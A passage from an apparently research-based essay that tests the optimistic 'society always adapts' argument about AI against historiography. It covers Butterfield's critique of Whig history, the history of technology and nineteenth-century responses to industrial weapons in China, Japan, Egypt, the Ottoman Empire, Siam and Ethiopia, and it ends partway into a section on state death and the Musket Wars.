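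Butterfield attributed Whig history to abridgement rather than party loyalty, since Henry Hallam opposed the parliamentary reform of 1832 and still wrote history like a Whig. Anyone who condenses three centuries into a page has to leave things out, and the easiest rule is to keep whatever led to the present, so history becomes more Whig as it gets shorter. Specialists' corrections change little, because general historians add them to the old story as exceptions. The London Review of Books piece *Herbert Butterfield* argues that this gap between detailed research and general history troubled him more than Protestant or progressive bias did.

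Butterfield accepted that all historians have to abridge. He asked that a short version keep some hint of how complicated events were and not impose a pattern that the full story would rule out.

### Counting disasters as successes

Unlike survivorship bias, which removes cases from the record, Whig history changes how a writer judges the cases that remain. Suppose historians have complete records for 100 societies that met a disruptive machine. By the standards of the people who lived through it, 50 came out well and 50 badly. In 30 of the bad cases, the grandchildren prospered. A historian who judges every society by how the grandchildren fared will report 80 successes. He has omitted no cases, and his figure is right if the question is whether societies eventually recover. But it is misleading as reassurance for the generation that will live through the change, because only 50 of the societies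 came out well by that generation's standards.

Butterfield came close to describing both survivorship bias and Whig history. He wrote that unless a calamity destroys a generation or a state, later generations will make the best of it. The Whig historian then sees only "the acquired advantages and the happy readjustments". His examples were the Black Death and the Great Fire of London, and he admitted that the point was nearly a tautology.

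If survivors nearly always get some good out of a disaster, then nearly every surviving society "adjusted", and we learn little from this about how bad the disaster was. Many English labourers earned more after the Black Death, but nobody takes this as a reason to worry less about plague. If a list of past societies also leaves out the ones that were destroyed, it will contain no failures.

Butterfield's argument applies to pessimists too. He denied that adding a speech for the prosecution to one for the defence makes true history. Someone who tells industrialisation as one long loss of human control, with the Luddites as prophets, has only swapped the heroes and the villains. Butterfield also wanted historians to look for differences between past and present and to break down the analogies that readers bring with them. Taken strictly, this would rule out both forecasting the effects of AI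 from those of steam and drawing lessons from past regimes, as Kulveit and colleagues do. That seems too strict, since a forecaster has to start from some past cases. But it does mean that whoever draws an analogy has to show that the cases are alike.

### What historians of technology left out

Whig histories of technology often treat machines themselves as progress. Marx (2010), in *Technology*, traces this view in the United States. Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson valued inventions as a means to a freer and more just society. By 1847, Senator Daniel Webster was presenting the railway and the telegraph as progress in their own right, in a speech at the opening of a stretch of railway in New Hampshire. His most influential constituents were factory owners, merchants and financiers. If the spread of machines counts as progress, any society that adopts many machines has adapted by definition.

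Some historians tried to break the habit. Melvin Kranzberg founded the Society for the History of Technology in 1958 and its journal, *Technology and Culture*, the following year. His best-known maxim was that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. He illustrated it with the pesticide DDT, according to a memoir of him in the *Virginia Quarterly Review*. Western countries banned DDT after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) publicised the damage it did to wildlife. India kept using it because substitutes cost more and preventing malaria mattered more there. A writer who lists DDT as a success or a failure has to decide whose standards to apply.

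John Staudenmaier examined how far the new field had changed. His book *Technology's Storytellers* (1985) analysed nearly 300 articles from Kranzberg's journal. He looked for patterns in the periods, places and types of technology that authors chose, according to Penguin Random House's summary of the book. He also sorted the articles by approach, as he explained in *The Frailties and Beauties of Technological Creativity*, an interview in Invention & Technology. Internalist articles dealt with a machine's design, contextual articles connected the design to the society around it, and external articles, such as a history of the Patent Office, left design out.

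Staudenmaier found that internalists usually took technological progress for granted. More surprisingly, so did many contextual historians, who often depicted technology as a force that swept aside anyone who failed to keep up. He complained that the field neglected what Western ideas of progress had done to non-Western peoples. He was more hopeful in the interview, because younger scholars had begun to study gender and conflicts between workers and managers.

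His study shows what specialists focused on. It can't be used to estimate how likely a failure is to enter the record, because nobody knows how many failures there were. Still, if people who spent years in the archives had these blind spots, a columnist working from summaries of their books is likely to have them too.

Popular versions were cruder. Staudenmaier told Invention & Technology about a ride at Disney's EPCOT park that invited visitors to laugh at early forms of transport. When the ride reached about 1920, serious music began, and a serious voice described how engineers had solved the problems one by one. Reading notes on oook.info, titled *The Whig Interpretation of History*, reproduce an advertisement he quoted, which the manufacturer United Technologies ran in 1983. It described people who wanted to slow down as "disoriented by the pace" and called longing for the primitive "utter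 folly". The advertisement repeats Butterfield's division of people into friends and enemies of progress, and also presents the enemies as confused.

### Explaining the bicycle

To avoid Whig history, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed in 1984 that historians adopt a rule from the sociology of science and explain successful and failed technologies by the same kinds of causes. Under this rule, historians can't say that one technology succeeded because it worked and another failed because people were prejudiced against it, since whether a machine "works" is part of what they have to explain.

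Pinch and Bijker's main example was the bicycle. In the 1870s the usual model was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and risky, while many women and older men thought it too dangerous to ride. They argued that the two groups were in effect looking at different machines, one that worked and one that didn't. In 1879 Harry Lawson brought out the Bicyclette, which had a chain driving the rear wheel. It looks so much like the ancestor of a modern bicycle that a Whig account gives it a prominent place, but it sold badly, and some modified high-wheelers that few people now remember did better.

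The air-filled tyre had a similar history. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders using it began to win. After that, people saw it as a way to go faster, and both sportsmen and cautious riders had a reason to want the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle. Saying that the better design won explains little, because people were still working out what "better" meant.

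The rule has limits. Physical constraints restrict what people can build, which Staudenmaier illustrated with the example of trying to make an internal-combustion engine out of hardwood. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, object that most work in this tradition focuses on the choices of individuals and groups and has contributed little to the understanding of social structures. A study that begins with the groups who argued over a design can easily miss people who never had a say in it.

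Even so, the rule improves on the usual treatment of dangerous technologies. LeCun says nuclear-powered cars disappeared because they were too dangerous, but petrol cars have killed millions of people and are still in use. A historian seeking a symmetrical explanation would ask the same questions about both, including who stood to gain, who bore the risk and who could refuse. People who fear gradual disempowerment ask something close to that last question.

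### Counting what people used

The historian David Edgerton made a different complaint in a 1998 essay and later in *The Shock of the Old*. He argued that most histories of technology are histories of invention, because historians concentrate on the time when a machine was new and few people had one, and pay little attention to the time when most people did. He proposed studying technologies in use. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 took more than half a million horses, though it is better known for its tanks. The rickshaw, which came from Japan around 1870, spread through Asian cities in the same decades as the railway and the tram.

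Edgerton's approach changes the dates of the examples used in the adaptation argument. The historian John Kanefsky estimates that Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam in 1800 and about two million in 1870, although most accounts place steam in the eighteenth century. Britain therefore had little steam power to adapt to by 1800, and most of its adjustment came long after the famous inventions.

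Slow spread helps optimists in one respect, because it gives institutions time to adapt. It also means that a calm first decade is poor evidence about later ones. Heavy use doesn't prove that a technology made much difference, as Edgerton stressed, because people might have managed almost as well with the next best alternative. The economist Robert Fogel had earlier argued that canals and wagons could have carried much of the freight on American railways at moderate extra cost.

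### The case for some Whig history

Critics soon noticed problems in Butterfield's own work. He named hardly any of the historians he was attacking. In 1944 he published *The Englishman and His History*, a patriotic book that praised the Whig tradition for teaching the English political moderation, and the historian E. H. Carr accused him of reversing himself. Butterfield replied that he had written the disputed passages long before. Jardine (2003), in *Whigs and Stories*, finds little inconsistency, because in the later book Butterfield praised the effect of Whig history on politics but still denied that it was good history. Jardine is more critical of *The Origins of Modern Science* (1949), in which Butterfield kept mostly to the traditional great discoverers even though he had declared that mistakes and blind alleys were important.

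Jardine also points out that Butterfield accepted that technology and science had progressed, but doubted that progress ran in a straight line or that its supporters had achieved it alone. In *On Whiggism* (1983), the historian of science A. Rupert Hall went further in defending hindsight. He argued that scientific knowledge really has grown and that a history that ignored this would leave out something important. Without any hindsight, historians could not say which disease had killed someone if his own doctors hadn't known. They could hardly describe a transition, because they wouldn't know what it led to, and they could not ask whether a society had adjusted.

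The historian William Cronon defended historical storytelling in *Two Cheers for the Whig Interpretation of History* (2012), a column he wrote as president of the American Historical Association. If all history is abridged, and abridging it makes it Whig, then any history that the public will read must be Whig to some degree. Cronon thought writers could still avoid the worst faults of Whig history by understanding people on their own terms and admitting that events might have gone differently. Critics can therefore fairly fault columnists for how they use their limited space, but not for being brief.

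The best defence of the optimists rests on measurements rather than narrative. Records of births and deaths show that life expectancy at birth in England was about 40 in the 1840s and is about 80 now. Neither this increase nor the large rise in real incomes depends on whether the historian sympathises with the mill owner or the weaver. Butterfield's criticism applies only when a writer goes beyond the figures, for instance by crediting machines with gains that also came from sewers and vaccines, or by treating longer lives as proof that people kept control of their affairs.

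### Nine past panics, line by line

The criticism can be applied to Dossier's list of nine technology scares. The article draws on Techlashed, an interactive timeline of moral panics by Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University. The table lists each fear as the article presents it, along with any reply that is more specific than saying the technology became ordinary.

| Technology | Feared harm | Specific reply |
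|---|---|---|
| Writing | Weak memory and a mere appearance of wisdom | None |
| Printing press | Too much information and corrupted morals | The Reformation, mass literacy and modern science followed |
| Bicycle | "Bicycle face" and ruined bodies | None |
| Telegraph | The end of leisure | None |
| Kodak camera | Loss of privacy | Photography did not end civilisation |
| Radio | Children addicted to crime dramas; degenerate music | None |
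| Television | The break-up of the family | None |
| Video games | Violent delinquents | Research has not confirmed it |
| Internet and social media | All the earlier fears together | We are all still here |

Only the line on video games compares the fear with evidence about the feared harm, and it is roughly fair. The American Psychological Association has found too little evidence to blame violent games for violent behaviour, although it reports a small link with milder aggression such as shouting and pushing.

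Five lines give no specific reply and rely on the reader finding the fear silly, which is judging the past by the present. This does no harm in the case of the bicycle, because cycling doesn't disfigure faces and a doctor in the 1890s could have checked. Writing is different because, as algon33 noted, people who had books did memorise less, though this no longer bothers us. A historian could investigate whether the telegraph cut into leisure or television weakened family life, but the article doesn't address either question. It cites a 1941 study that found most of the surveyed children addicted to radio crime dramas, but doesn't explain what was wrong with the study. It also omits more serious worries about broadcasting, such as propaganda like that of the Rwandan radio station that urged its listeners in 1994 to kill their Tutsi neighbours.

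The article lists the Reformation, Butterfield's own example, among the good things that printing brought instead of the feared harm. But a Catholic scholar of 1520 who feared that cheap books would spread false doctrine would have seen the Reformation as proof that he was right, and the century of religious war that followed would have given him no reason to change his mind. The article can count the Reformation as a benefit only by judging it from the present and leaving out that century.

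Survivors of almost anything could give Dossier's reply on the internet, and too little time has passed for even a Whig historian to judge the internet's effects. Dossier concedes that job losses are painful for the people they hit, and it calls the old fears "badly aimed" rather than crazy. But it treats the disruption as temporary without saying when it ended in any of the nine cases.

None of the nine lines describes how people adjusted. The people whom the Kodak line presents as panicking helped to bring about the adjustment. They objected to strangers photographing them without permission, and few people in 1888 expected cameras to end civilisation. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis cited instantaneous photographs when they argued for a legal right to privacy, and in 1903 New York barred businesses from using a person's picture in advertising without written consent.

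## Japan, China and other states facing industrial weapons

Dossier's nine scares all come from Europe and North America, where people mostly encountered new machines as buyers or workers. Between about 1840 and 1914, many states elsewhere first encountered steamships, rifled guns and factory production through foreign navies. They had to learn to use and make them while defending themselves against the countries that already had them.

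Japan is the usual success story and China the usual failure. In the blog post *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*, Pseudoerasmus (2014) mentions reformers in the Ottoman Empire, Iran, Egypt and late imperial China, and concludes that only Japan managed to remake its institutions, import Western technology and keep its economy growing. If that is right, an optimist who cites Japan is treating the best performer as typical, as financial economists did with American shares.

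### China from the Opium Wars to 1912

When Chinese officials tried to stop the opium trade, Britain sent a fleet whose steamships could move up rivers against wind and current. China lost the war of 1839–42, ceded Hong Kong and opened Shanghai and other ports to foreign trade. It lost a second war, fought from 1856 to 1860, in which British and French troops marched into Beijing. Under a series of unequal treaties, it gave up control of its tariffs and its right to try foreigners in its own courts. In 1858 the Qing, China's ruling dynasty, ceded 600,000 square kilometres to Russia to avoid a war on two fronts.

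The Qing were also fighting the Taiping rebellion (1850–64). Historians usually put the dead at 20 to 30 million, most from hunger and disease, though no reliable census exists and some estimates are much higher. Defeat by Britain had weakened the dynasty's authority, but the rebellion grew out of poverty, local feuds and a new religion, so these deaths shouldn't all be counted as a failure to cope with industrial weapons.

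The rebellion did change how China could respond to those weapons. To defeat the rebels, the court let provincial officials raise their own armies and collect a new tax on goods in transit, the lijin. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) describes how the provinces kept much of this independence after the rebellion.

Provincial officials then led the Self-Strengthening Movement, a programme of military and industrial reform that ran from 1861 to 1895. They founded the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai and a navy yard at Fuzhou, along with mines, ironworks, telegraph lines and schools of foreign languages. They faced strong opposition. Conservative officials called reformers traitors, and China's first working railway, 14.5 kilometres long, was dismantled in 1877 amid local unrest.

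In 1894–95 Japan destroyed China's northern fleet, beat its army and took Taiwan and a huge indemnity. The Qing court committed itself to reforming government, education and the army along Japanese lines only after another defeat, by an alliance of eight powers in 1900. Its reforms included creating provincial assemblies. When soldiers mutinied in the city of Wuchang in 1911, the assemblies declared their provinces independent, and the dynasty fell the following year.

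### Japan from 1853 to 1895

Few observers in 1850 would have expected Japan to do better. Japan's military ruler, the shogun, directly governed only 15% of the country. About 260 lords ran the rest as domains with their own armies, taxes and laws, and Japan had no national treasury or army.

In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun gave way and signed treaties much like China's. Two strong southern domains, Satsuma and Choshu, took a harder line, and Western warships bombarded both. In 1868 they and their allies overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name. They had promised to expel the Western "barbarians", but they copied the West once they were in power.

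In 1871 Japan's new government replaced the domains with prefectures. By 1873 it had also introduced compulsory schooling, conscription and a national land tax of 3% of the land's value. The samurai, the hereditary warrior class, lost their stipends and their right to carry swords.

Ordinary Japanese people resisted these changes much as Chinese people did. In some places they rioted over a rumour that the new telegraph lines carried the population's blood to foreigners who drank it. As many as 100,000 farmers joined some of the risings of the 1870s. The government crushed the risings and often executed the leaders, but it also made concessions. It cut the land tax to 2.5% in 1877, and in 1880 it reduced compulsory schooling from a planned eight years to three. The last great samurai revolt, in Satsuma, failed in 1877. In 1895, Japan's conscript army and new navy defeated China.

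Japan succeeded as a country, but it adapted by replacing its government. The shogunate fell only fifteen years after Perry arrived, while the Qing dynasty lasted seventy years after its first defeat by Britain. If adaptation means that existing institutions cope, the Qing did better than the shogunate.

### Size and the direction of the threat

Koyama and colleagues explain the difference between Japan and China by their size and by where their enemies came from. In their model, a country is a line that enemies can attack at one end or both. A government chooses a base and builds up military and administrative power there, and this power weakens with distance from the base. If the government leaves too long a stretch undefended, the people there revolt. Either one government defends the whole line, or two governments divide it.

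An invented example shows how a country's size can determine whether one government or two would cost less. Suppose the country is a line of length L and faces an attack of strength 2 at each end. A government's power falls by 1 with each unit of distance from its base, and a government with power M at its base costs 5 + M². A single government in the middle needs a power of 2 + L/2 to stop both attacks at the border. This costs 5 + 2.5², or 11.25, if L is 1, and 30 if L is 6. Two governments, one at each end with a power of 2, cost 18 together at either length, so the country does better to unite if L is 1 and to divide if L is 6.

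Dividing the country also limits what its governments can impose on their own people. On the line of length 6, each government's power extends only two units, so neither has any in the middle third. They can keep out invaders, but they can't impose a land tax or a railway on people there who don't want one. The small country's single government can reach everybody.

Before 1840 the main danger to China came from the northern steppe, and a single strong government in Beijing was suited to meeting it. Afterwards Russia threatened China by land and Western navies threatened it by sea, and in 1874 its leading officials argued over which frontier to defend first. They also had little control over the countryside, where they often couldn't prevent attacks on missionaries and could only pay compensation later. In Japan, most of the rival leaders had concluded by the 1860s that a small country needed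 a single government to survive, and they disagreed mainly about who would run it. On this account, uniting and reforming Japan served the same purpose as defending it, so open-mindedness alone doesn't explain how its leaders differed from China's.

Koyama and colleagues extend the argument to small states that lost their independence, such as Korea, Vietnam and the sultanate of Sulu in the southern Philippines, and to large empires that collapsed, such as Russia in 1917 and the Ottoman Empire in 1922. These cases fit the theory but don't test it severely. Germany and Austria-Hungary were much smaller than Russia and also lost their monarchies after defeat in the First World War, so defeat may explain the collapses better than size does. The model also assumes that any government with enough reach will reform successfully. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the available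 Western institutions came from countries much smaller than China. In 1850 the United States had 23 million people, while the Chinese province of Jiangsu alone had 44 million.

### Tax collectors the ruler could not watch

Another explanation is that the Qing state was poor because it couldn't control its own officials. Economists call this an agency problem, because the ruler depends on agents who have their own interests and whom he can't fully monitor. Sng and Moriguchi, in *Asia's Little Divergence*, argue that the problem grows with the size of the country. If a ruler orders high taxes, he makes it easier for distant officials to secretly collect even more for themselves, which may cause a revolt. He therefore keeps taxes low and the government small.

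Ma and Rubin (2019), in *The paradox of power*, add that absolute power makes this worse. No law stops an absolute ruler from seizing his officials' wealth, so he can't credibly promise them good pay in return for honest work. He may do best by paying them little, asking them for little revenue and overlooking what they take for themselves. This would explain why the Qing, who had more power over their subjects than most European governments did, collected less tax from them.

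Koyama and colleagues report that the Qing state's recorded silver income rose from 105 million to 235 million taels between 1903 and 1908. Much of the increase was existing revenue that provinces had concealed from the court and now declared in expectation of a fiscal reform.

Provincial control of money was not entirely wasteful, however. LSE's *How decentralised tax collection in Qing China led to industrialisation* (2022) reports that local governments invested lijin revenue in modern industry because a larger economy would bring them more tax later. They kept doing this for decades after the dynasty fell. The arrangement may therefore have helped the economy even though it weakened the court, and a verdict that "China failed" obscures these different effects.

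Comparing two countries can't show which of these causes mattered most. China was larger than Japan, more absolutist, more lightly taxed and more exposed by land, so each theory fits both cases. The causes also overlap, since distance makes it harder both to supervise officials and to defend borders.

### Books in Japanese

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, compare industries because there are too few countries to compare. They propose that businesses could adopt industrial technology only if people could read about it in their own language. Using library catalogues in 33 languages, they found that 84% of technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

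Japanese readers also had few technical books until their government intervened. Translators had no words for many of the machines, so the government paid for technical dictionaries and then for large numbers of translations. It employed 74% of the translators whose employers could be identified. By 1890 only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

Japan's exports changed at about the same time. In 1883, fifteen years after the shogun's fall, 80% of them were still primary products such as raw materials. The share of manufactures tripled over the next thirteen years and then stayed at around 60% until the Second World War.

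To test whether the books had contributed to this, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely the wording of each industry's English technical manuals matched that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals matched closely and charcoal manuals did not, which suggests that textile makers had more to learn from British inventions. Industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster and their productivity 1.2 points faster. The pattern appeared in Japan only after the translations had come out, and it did not appear in most regions without technical books in their own language.

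This is better evidence than a comparison of two countries, because anything that helped all Japanese industries equally can't explain it. It is weaker support for the claim that a country needed such books to industrialise. Japan was the only non-Western country to translate on this scale and the only one to industrialise early, so that claim depends on one success. The theory also explains growth rather than survival. By 1883 Japan had already abolished the domains, built a national army and put down its last great revolt, although its economy had grown by only 0.6% per person a year since 1870.

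China had started translating early. *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms* (Elman, 2004) describes how the Jiangnan Arsenal employed Chinese and foreign translators to produce books on machinery and manufacturing. A Japanese diplomat bought twelve science and technology titles there in 1872, and his government kept buying the arsenal's books until 1877. Some of the period's scientific translations are now rare in Chinese libraries but easy to find in Japanese ones. The staff of the arsenal's own language school avoided using its translators' textbooks. China seems to have struggled to produce enough books and get people to read them, which again depended on what its government could do.

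### The case for the Qing reforms

Elman argues that the Qing reforms don't deserve their reputation for failure, and compares the Chinese yards with Yokosuka, Japan's main naval dockyard. In 1872 the Jiangnan Arsenal built a warship with 26 guns and an engine of 1,800 horsepower. Yokosuka's largest wooden warships, completed in 1887–88, had 12 guns and 1,622 horsepower. Jiangnan had built five iron-hulled warships by 1875, more than a decade before Japan completed its first. Yokosuka pulled ahead only around 1889, when French engineers arrived with designs for modern steel and iron ships.

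If China had the better shipyards for so long, its defeats at sea need another explanation. Elman points to organisation, as the Qing had four separate fleets under rival commanders. In August 1884 a French squadron destroyed almost all of the Fuzhou fleet in fifteen minutes, having anchored near it before any declaration of war. Li Hongzhang, who controlled the northern fleet, had sent two ships to help but then withdrew them. Ten years later the southern officers kept most of their ships out of the war with Japan in revenge.

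China's northern fleet, roughly equal to the whole Japanese navy, therefore fought almost alone. At the battle of the Yalu River in September 1894, each side had twelve ships. The Chinese ships had thicker armour and heavier guns, but the Japanese ships were faster and fired much more rapidly. The Japanese hit with about 15% of their shots and the Chinese with about 10%. The Chinese were also short of ammunition, and corrupt suppliers had filled some of their shells with cement.

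Few people had expected Japan to defeat China. The foreign press generally predicted a Chinese victory, and the Japanese emperor was so unsure of the outcome that he waited for the first successes before sending messengers to announce the war at the imperial shrines. Afterwards almost everyone decided that China's reforms had been hopeless from the start. In 1880 John Fryer, an English missionary who had spent years translating science books for the arsenal, rejected the idea that foreign powers would rule China, but in 1895 he wrote that the doom of the Chinese language "seems to be inevitable". In *China and the World History of Science*, Elman says that each side rewrote its history after the war, to celebrate Japan or to lament the Qing. This is Whig history as Butterfield described it, except that people who had lived through the events wrote it within a few years.

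Tonio Andrade reaches a similar conclusion about the army and navy in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016). According to Reed College's article on the book, he attributes China's defeat in 1894–95 to Japan's better manoeuvring and fighting rather than to a gap in weapons. He recognises earlier technical problems, such as a shortage of precision tools for making other machines. A review titled *Age of Gunpowder* agrees that the reformers succeeded with military hardware, and places the weakness in China's institutions.

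The historian Stephen Halsey argues more broadly that the Qing built a stronger state under foreign pressure and so escaped the fate of India and Vietnam. In *Quest For Power*, a review of Halsey's book of the same name, Mirsky (2015) objects that European forces and officers were crucial to the defeat of the Taiping, and that foreign powers had no reason to take over a country whose government kept the administration running for them. He is especially scornful of Halsey's suggestion that replacing imported opium with home-grown opium showed resilience. Another reviewer of the book welcomes the long view but complains that Halsey covers everything after the Qing in an epilogue of about twenty pages, although much of his case depends on that period.

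Elman argues persuasively that China acquired the technology and that hindsight made its reforms look worse than they were. But adapting to steam warships also meant training crews, coordinating fleets and supplying working shells, and the Qing did these things too badly for their adaptation to count as a success. Someone who compared only the two countries' machines in 1875 would have judged China better adapted than Japan.

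### Egypt, the Ottoman Empire, Siam and Ethiopia

Egypt started earliest, under Muhammad Ali, who governed it from 1805 and obeyed the Ottoman sultan only in name. He built a conscript army, a shipyard and state cotton mills, and his troops twice defeated the sultan's in the 1830s. Britain and its allies then drove him out of Syria and limited his army to 18,000 men. His successors borrowed heavily in Europe for railways, palaces and the Suez Canal. Egypt went bankrupt in 1876, and European officials took control of its budget. When Egyptian army officers led a revolt against this control, Britain invaded in 1882 and stayed. It made Egypt a formal protectorate in December 1914 and recognised its independence in 1922, but kept troops there.

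The Ottoman sultan destroyed his old infantry corps, the Janissaries, in 1826, and he and his successors spent the following decades reforming the army, the law and the schools. They too borrowed more than they could repay. From 1881 a council of foreign creditors collected several of the empire's taxes, and by 1913 the empire had lost nearly all its land in Europe. It still defeated a British and French invasion at Gallipoli in 1915. After the empire lost the First World War, Turkish nationalists fought off a partition, abolished the sultanate in 1922 and founded a republic.

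Siam, now Thailand, signed an unequal treaty with Britain in 1855. King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, replaced local lords with salaried officials, built railways and introduced conscription. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam ceded most of what is now Laos. It later gave up territory in Cambodia and Malaya as well. Britain and France agreed in 1896 to leave the centre of the country alone as a buffer between their colonies. A coup in 1932 ended the kings' absolute power but not the dynasty.

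Ethiopia had almost no industry. Emperor Menelik II bought rifles and artillery abroad, some of them from Italy, and in 1896 he used them to destroy an invading Italian army at Adwa. Ethiopia stayed independent for forty years. In 1935 Italy invaded again with aircraft and mustard gas, and by May 1936 it had taken the capital and driven Emperor Haile Selassie into exile. He returned in 1941, after British and Ethiopian forces had defeated the Italians.

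The table shows how these four states, along with China and Japan, stood in the summer of 1914 and at the end of 1937. "Old regime" means the dynasty or form of government that first faced industrial weapons.

| State | Independent in 1914 | Old regime in 1914 | Independent in 1937 | Old regime in 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | No, fell in 1868 | Yes | No |
| China | Yes, under unequal treaties | No, fell in 1912 | Yes, but Japan held much of the east | No |
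| Egypt | No, under British occupation | Yes, under British control | Formally, with British troops present | Yes |
| Ottoman Empire | Yes | Yes, though officers held the real power | Yes, as Turkey | No, fell in 1922 |
| Siam | Yes, after losing land | Yes | Yes | The dynasty, without absolute power |
| Ethiopia | Yes | Yes | No, under Italian occupation | No, emperor in exile |

Five of the six states were independent in 1914 and five in 1937, if Egypt's formal independence counts. Between those years Ethiopia had lost its independence and Egypt had gained it. Four of the six old regimes were still in place in 1914 but only two in 1937, and one of those had lost most of its power. Even this is a favourable selection, because it leaves out the peoples whom industrial states had conquered outright.

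None of the theories about Japan and China explains all four of the other states. Siam had fewer people than Korea or Vietnam but outlasted both, which counts against the idea that the weakest states fall first. Siam's reforms helped, and so did its position between two empires that each preferred a buffer to a shared border. Egypt built modern factories and an army decades before Japan did, but lost its independence mainly through debt. Ethiopia survived without factories because it could buy weapons, but buying them was no longer enough once the weapons changed.

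### Japan in 1905, 1945 and 1970

In 1905 Japan looked like a complete success. It had escaped colonisation, recovered the right to try foreigners in its own courts, beaten China and just defeated Russia, a great power. Koreans would have judged it differently, since Japan made their country a protectorate that year and annexed it in 1910.

By the end of the war in 1945, about three million Japanese people had died, and American bombers had burned most of Japan's large cities and dropped atomic bombs on two. Japan had also killed many millions of people elsewhere, most of them in China. Foreign troops occupied Japan until 1952, the outcome its leaders had set out to prevent in 1868.

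By 1970 Japan was a democracy with the second-largest market economy in the world. Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024) calls Japan's growth after 1945 its "second miracle" and its industrialisation in the late nineteenth century the first. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a history of two miracles leaves out the catastrophe between them.

Some of the institutions that made Japan a success in 1905 contributed to the disaster of 1945. The reformers had placed the armed forces under the emperor rather than the cabinet, which later allowed officers to start wars that civilian ministers couldn't stop. They had also learned from the Western powers that a modern state should have colonies. An optimist could reply that the Second World War has nothing to do with how Japan adapted to steamships and rifles. This is partly right, because Japan had party governments in the 1920s,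 and a different response to the Depression might have kept the army out of power.

The verdict also depends on what the writer measures. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, income per person in Japan fell by about half between 1940 and 1945, but was still a little higher than in 1905. By 1970 it had risen about sevenfold from its 1945 level. A chart of income in 1905, 1945 and 1970 would therefore show only growth, although Japan had lost its independence by the second date and regained it by the third.

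The choice of end date can reverse the comparison between Japan and China. In 1945 China was one of the victors, free of the unequal treaties and about to take a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council, while Japan was under occupation. By 1970 Japan was rich, and China was poor and in the Cultural Revolution. All six countries in the table are independent today, so a survey ending now could count six successful adaptations, including the Qing dynasty's, even though the dynasty fell in 1912.

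## States and peoples that did not survive

Unlike those six countries, many states that faced industrial armies in the same decades have disappeared, and political scientists have tried to count them.

### Counting dead states

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal notes that nearly half of the states on the world map of 1816 no longer exist. As she explains in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. This can happen peacefully, as it did when Texas joined the United States in 1845. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died about once every three years, at a time when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently, when an enemy army took the capital or annexed the territory.

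By the same definition, Ethiopia died in 1936 and Japan in 1945, and both later regained independence. The fall of the Qing in 1912 wouldn't count as a state death, because no foreign government took over China's foreign policy. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later returned, so the results of a survey also depend on its date. For example, a survey in 1930 would have listed Korea as dead, while one today would list two surviving Korean states.

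Fazal looked for the causes of these deaths in *State Death in the International System* (2004). States caught between two rivals died significantly more often than others, because neither rival could trust the other to leave the state between them alone. Siam was an exception, surviving in that position. Fazal found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival, which counts against the view that states survived by mastering the new weapons.

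She also found that violent state death almost stopped after 1945, and she attributes much of this change to an international norm against conquest. An optimist could fairly call that norm an adaptation to industrial war, but it came too late to save the states that had already died.

### The missing states of Africa and Asia

The standard list of states comes from the Correlates of War project, a database on wars and the countries that fought them. For the years before 1920, it includes a state only if it had at least 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. The list has 23 states for 1820, all in Europe and the Americas, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Before Colonization*, a 2025 book by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths. Butcher and Griffiths count about 219 for the same year.

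Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset*, identified 363 states between 1816 and 2011, of which 100 were completely new cases. The second version of their list, introduced in *States and their international relations since 1816* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020), has 482 states. According to Our World in Data's summary of the rules, a state must have at least 10,000 people, control over much of its territory and its own foreign relations to qualify. It also needs recognition from its peers, who don't have to be European.

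During the nineteenth century, the standard list of states grew as European governments opened diplomatic missions in Latin America and Asia, while the longer list shrank until the two converged around the First World War. The standard list then had fewer than 50 members. If the longer list had fallen close to that number, at least three quarters of the states that existed in 1820 had disappeared.

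A written rule also kept the states in most danger off the standard list. Fazal found that African and Asian countries that had only commercial treaties with the colonial powers were more likely to die than countries that hosted those powers' consulates and embassies. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab in India but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it had annexed all three by 1854. In *State Membership in the International System*, Fazal explains that she added states to her own count if they had signed treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France.

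Not all of these deaths were failures to adapt to technology. The East India Company had conquered much of India before it had steamships, and the ruler of Kabul, not a European army, ended Herat's independence in 1863. South Asia also had an unusually large number of states in 1816 because many had broken away from the Mughal Empire in the previous century. Herat and China each count once in a list of states, so the list can't show what share of humanity lost its independence.

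Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) goes further by including "territorial contenders", groups that govern land and people without diplomatic recognition. This greatly increases the number of deaths counted, and Lemke again finds no relation between a state's strength and its death. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, who also studies state survival, welcomes the new data but points out that Lemke counts a state as dead when such a group takes over its government. It's hard to see why that should count as a state death if an ordinary change of regime doesn't.

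### The Musket Wars

For some peoples, historians can trace the part a new technology played. Māori tribes in New Zealand fought one another long before Europeans brought guns, but their wars became much deadlier between about 1818 and 1840.

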